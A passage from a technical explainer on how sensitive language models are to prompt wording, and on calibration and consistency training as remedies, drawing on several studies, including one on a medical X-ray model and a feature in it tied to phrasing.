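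In Zhao and colleagues' tests on GPT-2 and GPT-3, calibration raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. When the largest GPT-3 model sorted news by topic with four solved examples, calibration raised its accuracy from 61.0 to 85.9 per cent and reduced the standard deviation across different sets of examples from 10.9 points to 1.3. Calibration also raised the average and worst accuracy across 15 prompt formats for film reviews. But on an entailment task with eight examples, it lowered the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 66.2 to 65.5 per cent.

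The choice of empty input also affects how much calibration helps. In one film-review test, accuracy was 66.5 per cent without calibration, 69.1 per cent with "the" as the empty input and 79.4 per cent with "the man." Zhao and colleagues averaged three empty inputs, which adds three runs for each new prompt. They conclude that calibration reduces the need to tune prompts but doesn't remove it. These gains were measured on old models, and calibration did very little for the newer model in Pecher and colleagues' MMLU comparison.

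### Training for equal outputs: an early experiment

Developers with access to the weights can train a model on several wordings of each request. They can also penalise it for giving different output probabilities when a request is paraphrased, a method called consistency training. Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023) tested both approaches in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*.

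They first collected 319 new instructions from 36 graduate students and gave them to five models from the Flan-T5, Alpaca and T0 families. Overall accuracy was 2.2 to 5.6 points lower than with instructions the models had seen in training. The researchers then had GPT-4 paraphrase training instructions and trained a soft prompt with the loss

loss = task loss + 0.8 × divergence between the two outputs

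The training penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is related to the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For the prompts in the first section, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is 0.14 from P1 to P2 and 0 from P1 to P3, so training would penalise only the change from P1 to P2.

The soft prompt raised Alpaca-7B's accuracy on new instructions for a set of varied tasks from 42.9 to 46.6 per cent, but only to 43.0 per cent without the penalty. Flan-T5-3B gained 1.8 points with the penalty, and both models gained less on MMLU. Sun and colleagues call these improvements modest. Training all of Flan-T5-3B's weights on the paraphrases lowered its accuracy on the varied tasks from 51.9 to 42.3 per cent.

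### Recent comparisons of training methods

Training on more varied instructions is simpler than adding a penalty. *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) reports that models trained on heavily altered instructions tended to perform better with both noisy and standard prompts.

Sadrieh and Štefánik compared several training methods on four base models, training on 48 datasets and testing on 11 from other kinds of tasks. PPCL penalises a model when its output probabilities differ between paraphrases of a prompt. CoIN pulls the hidden states of equivalent prompts together and pushes those of different prompts apart. The other methods differ only in how they group templates into batches, the sets of examples the model processes before each weight update. The table gives the average score when each dataset is tested with its worst template.

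| Training | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B | Llama3.2-1B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One template per dataset | 0.308 | 0.416 | 0.210 | 0.519 |
| Varied templates, mixed at random | 0.406 | 0.485 | 0.310 | 0.458 |
| Varied templates, one per batch | 0.449 | 0.462 | 0.363 | 0.493 |
| All templates for a question in one batch | 0.452 | 0.467 | 0.379 | 0.464 |
| PPCL | 0.368 | 0.480 | 0.316 | 0.470 |
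| CoIN | 0.392 | 0.480 | 0.302 | 0.530 |

Varied templates improved the worst score for three of the four models but lowered it for Llama3.1-8B. The more complicated methods rarely outperformed varied templates alone. The gap between the best and worst templates was still as high as 40 to 57 per cent of performance. For example, with one template per batch, Llama3.2-1B scored 0.634 with the best templates and 0.363 with the worst.

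Part of this gap may come from the form of the written answers. For Qwen3-8B trained on one template per dataset, the gap was 0.337 in word overlap but only 0.073 in accuracy under log-likelihood scoring. For Llama3.1-8B, the two gaps were similar, at 0.211 and 0.194.

Sadrieh and Štefánik recommend using one template per batch, arguing that mixing templates makes opposing updates cancel out. They found that at least two templates produced updates in opposite directions on 57 to 64 per cent of the weights. But even with only three templates, random directions would conflict on 75 per cent of the weights, so the templates agreed more than chance would predict. Putting all the templates for a question in one batch also gave both small models their highest scores on the worst template, although it lowered their best scores.

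PPCL's penalty reduced the divergence between templates on the tasks used in training but not on new ones. For Llama3.2-1B, the divergence at the start of the reply on training tasks was 0.024 with the penalty and 0.033 with one template per batch. On new tasks, it was 0.088 with the penalty and 0.080 with one template per batch. CoIN separated requests clearly at the end of the correct answer, where training applied its objective, but had little advantage at the end of the prompt, where the model begins its reply. These results cover one version of each approach, models with at most 8 billion parameters, and mostly short answers.

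Sadrieh tests another way to handle conflicting updates. For each weight, the method finds the overall direction of the templates' updates and averages only the updates in that direction. In the two small models, this nearly halved the variation between templates on individual questions, with little loss of accuracy. Sadrieh claims this benefit only for models in which training changes all the weights. A training run with several templates took six to ten hours, on one high-end processor for the small models and four for the larger ones. Developers do this training once, whereas voting and solved examples add computation to every request.

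### A medical model and a feature tied to phrasing

In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) combined consistency training with a search for the part of the model that responds to phrasing. They tested MedGemma-4B, which answers questions about medical images, on 158 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. Rephrasing changed the answer to 14.6 per cent of the questions. It also changed the margin (the log probability of "yes" minus that of "no") by 1.63 on average.

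"Is there pleural effusion?" and "Is pleural fluid present?" both ask about fluid around the lungs, but for one X-ray the first gave a margin of 8.75, a clear yes, and the second gave −0.625, a narrow no. To find what differed inside the model, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that describes a hidden state as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Feature 3818 in layer 17 rose from 0 under the first wording to 268 under the second. Removing this change raised the second margin to 2.0, which changed the answer to yes and recovered 28 per cent of the difference between the two margins.

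In a separate test on one image, the feature was strongly active for four questions about whether a finding was present and inactive for four about ruling it out. Sadanandan and Behzadan conclude that the feature distinguishes these two kinds of question. Their conclusion doesn't fit the pair above, because the feature was active for only one of those questions, though both are about whether fluid is present. The feature responds to phrasing, but it is unclear what it represents.

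The researchers then trained LoRA adapters, small sets of added weights, while leaving the original weights unchanged. The loss penalised both wrong answers and answers that differed between paraphrases. They trained adapters in layers 15 to 19 on 500 pairs of questions. Rephrasing then changed only 4.4 per cent of answers, and the average margin difference fell to 0.33. Accuracy fell from 84.2 to 82.3 per cent, a drop that was not statistically significant. On X-rays from another dataset, the share of changed answers fell from 13.6 to 7.8 per cent.

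They also compared adapters at different depths on a separate set of 355 examples.

| Layers trained | Average margin difference | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.87 | – |
| Early (0 to 10) | 0.26 | 86% |
| Middle (15 to 19) | 0.38 | 80% |
| Late (25 to 33) | 0.70 | 63% |

Although Feature 3818 is in layer 17, training the early layers reduced the difference most. Sadanandan and Behzadan suggest that early changes prevent the sensitivity from developing. The early adapters' small advantage over the middle ones could also come from covering more layers, 11 compared with five. The late adapters helped least even though they had the most trainable weights, so the number of weights can't explain their weaker result.

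Training could reduce the margin differences between paraphrases just by making all margins smaller, without making the model treat the paraphrases more alike. Comparing the differences with the average size of the margins would show how much of the reduction this explains.

### When a model ignores changes that matter

Consistency training can produce a model that gives the same answer to everything. When Sadanandan and Behzadan trained MedGemma without the penalty for wrong answers, it answered "Yes" to every question, and its accuracy fell to chance.

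Training a model to ignore phrasing could also cause less extreme failures, which are harder to notice. If an X-ray shows a collapsed lung, the answer to "Is there a collapsed lung?" is yes and to "Can you rule out a collapsed lung?" is no, but the model might answer both the same way. The second dataset in the medical study contained only questions about whether a finding was present, so a model with this fault could still have scored well on it.

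High accuracy doesn't prove that a model is following the instruction. On seven datasets, Sun and colleagues found that an 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 model did better on average with familiar instructions for the wrong task than with correct but unfamiliar ones.

If a supposed paraphrase in the training data changes the correct answer, consistency training teaches the model to ignore a difference in meaning that matters. Developers should therefore check training paraphrases as carefully as test variants.

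Developers can test for this problem by running the model on paraphrases and on the meaning-changing controls described earlier, before and after training. The made-up results below show why they need both kinds of prompt.

| Measurement | Before training | Model A after training | Model B after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average margin change between paraphrases | 1.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Average margin change after a control edit | 6.0 | 5.5 | 1.1 |
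| Correct answers to control questions | 85% | 84% | 52% |

The controls show that model A still responds to changes in meaning, while model B has become less responsive to all changes. Paraphrases alone don't show this difference, because the two trained models look equally good on them.

Developers can add controls with their correct answers to the training data, but they should keep some kinds of control only for testing, because a model trained on added negations might still ignore a changed number. They should also use controls to test systems that vote over paraphrases or repair prompts, because a paraphrase or repair can replace an unusual but intended request with a more common one.
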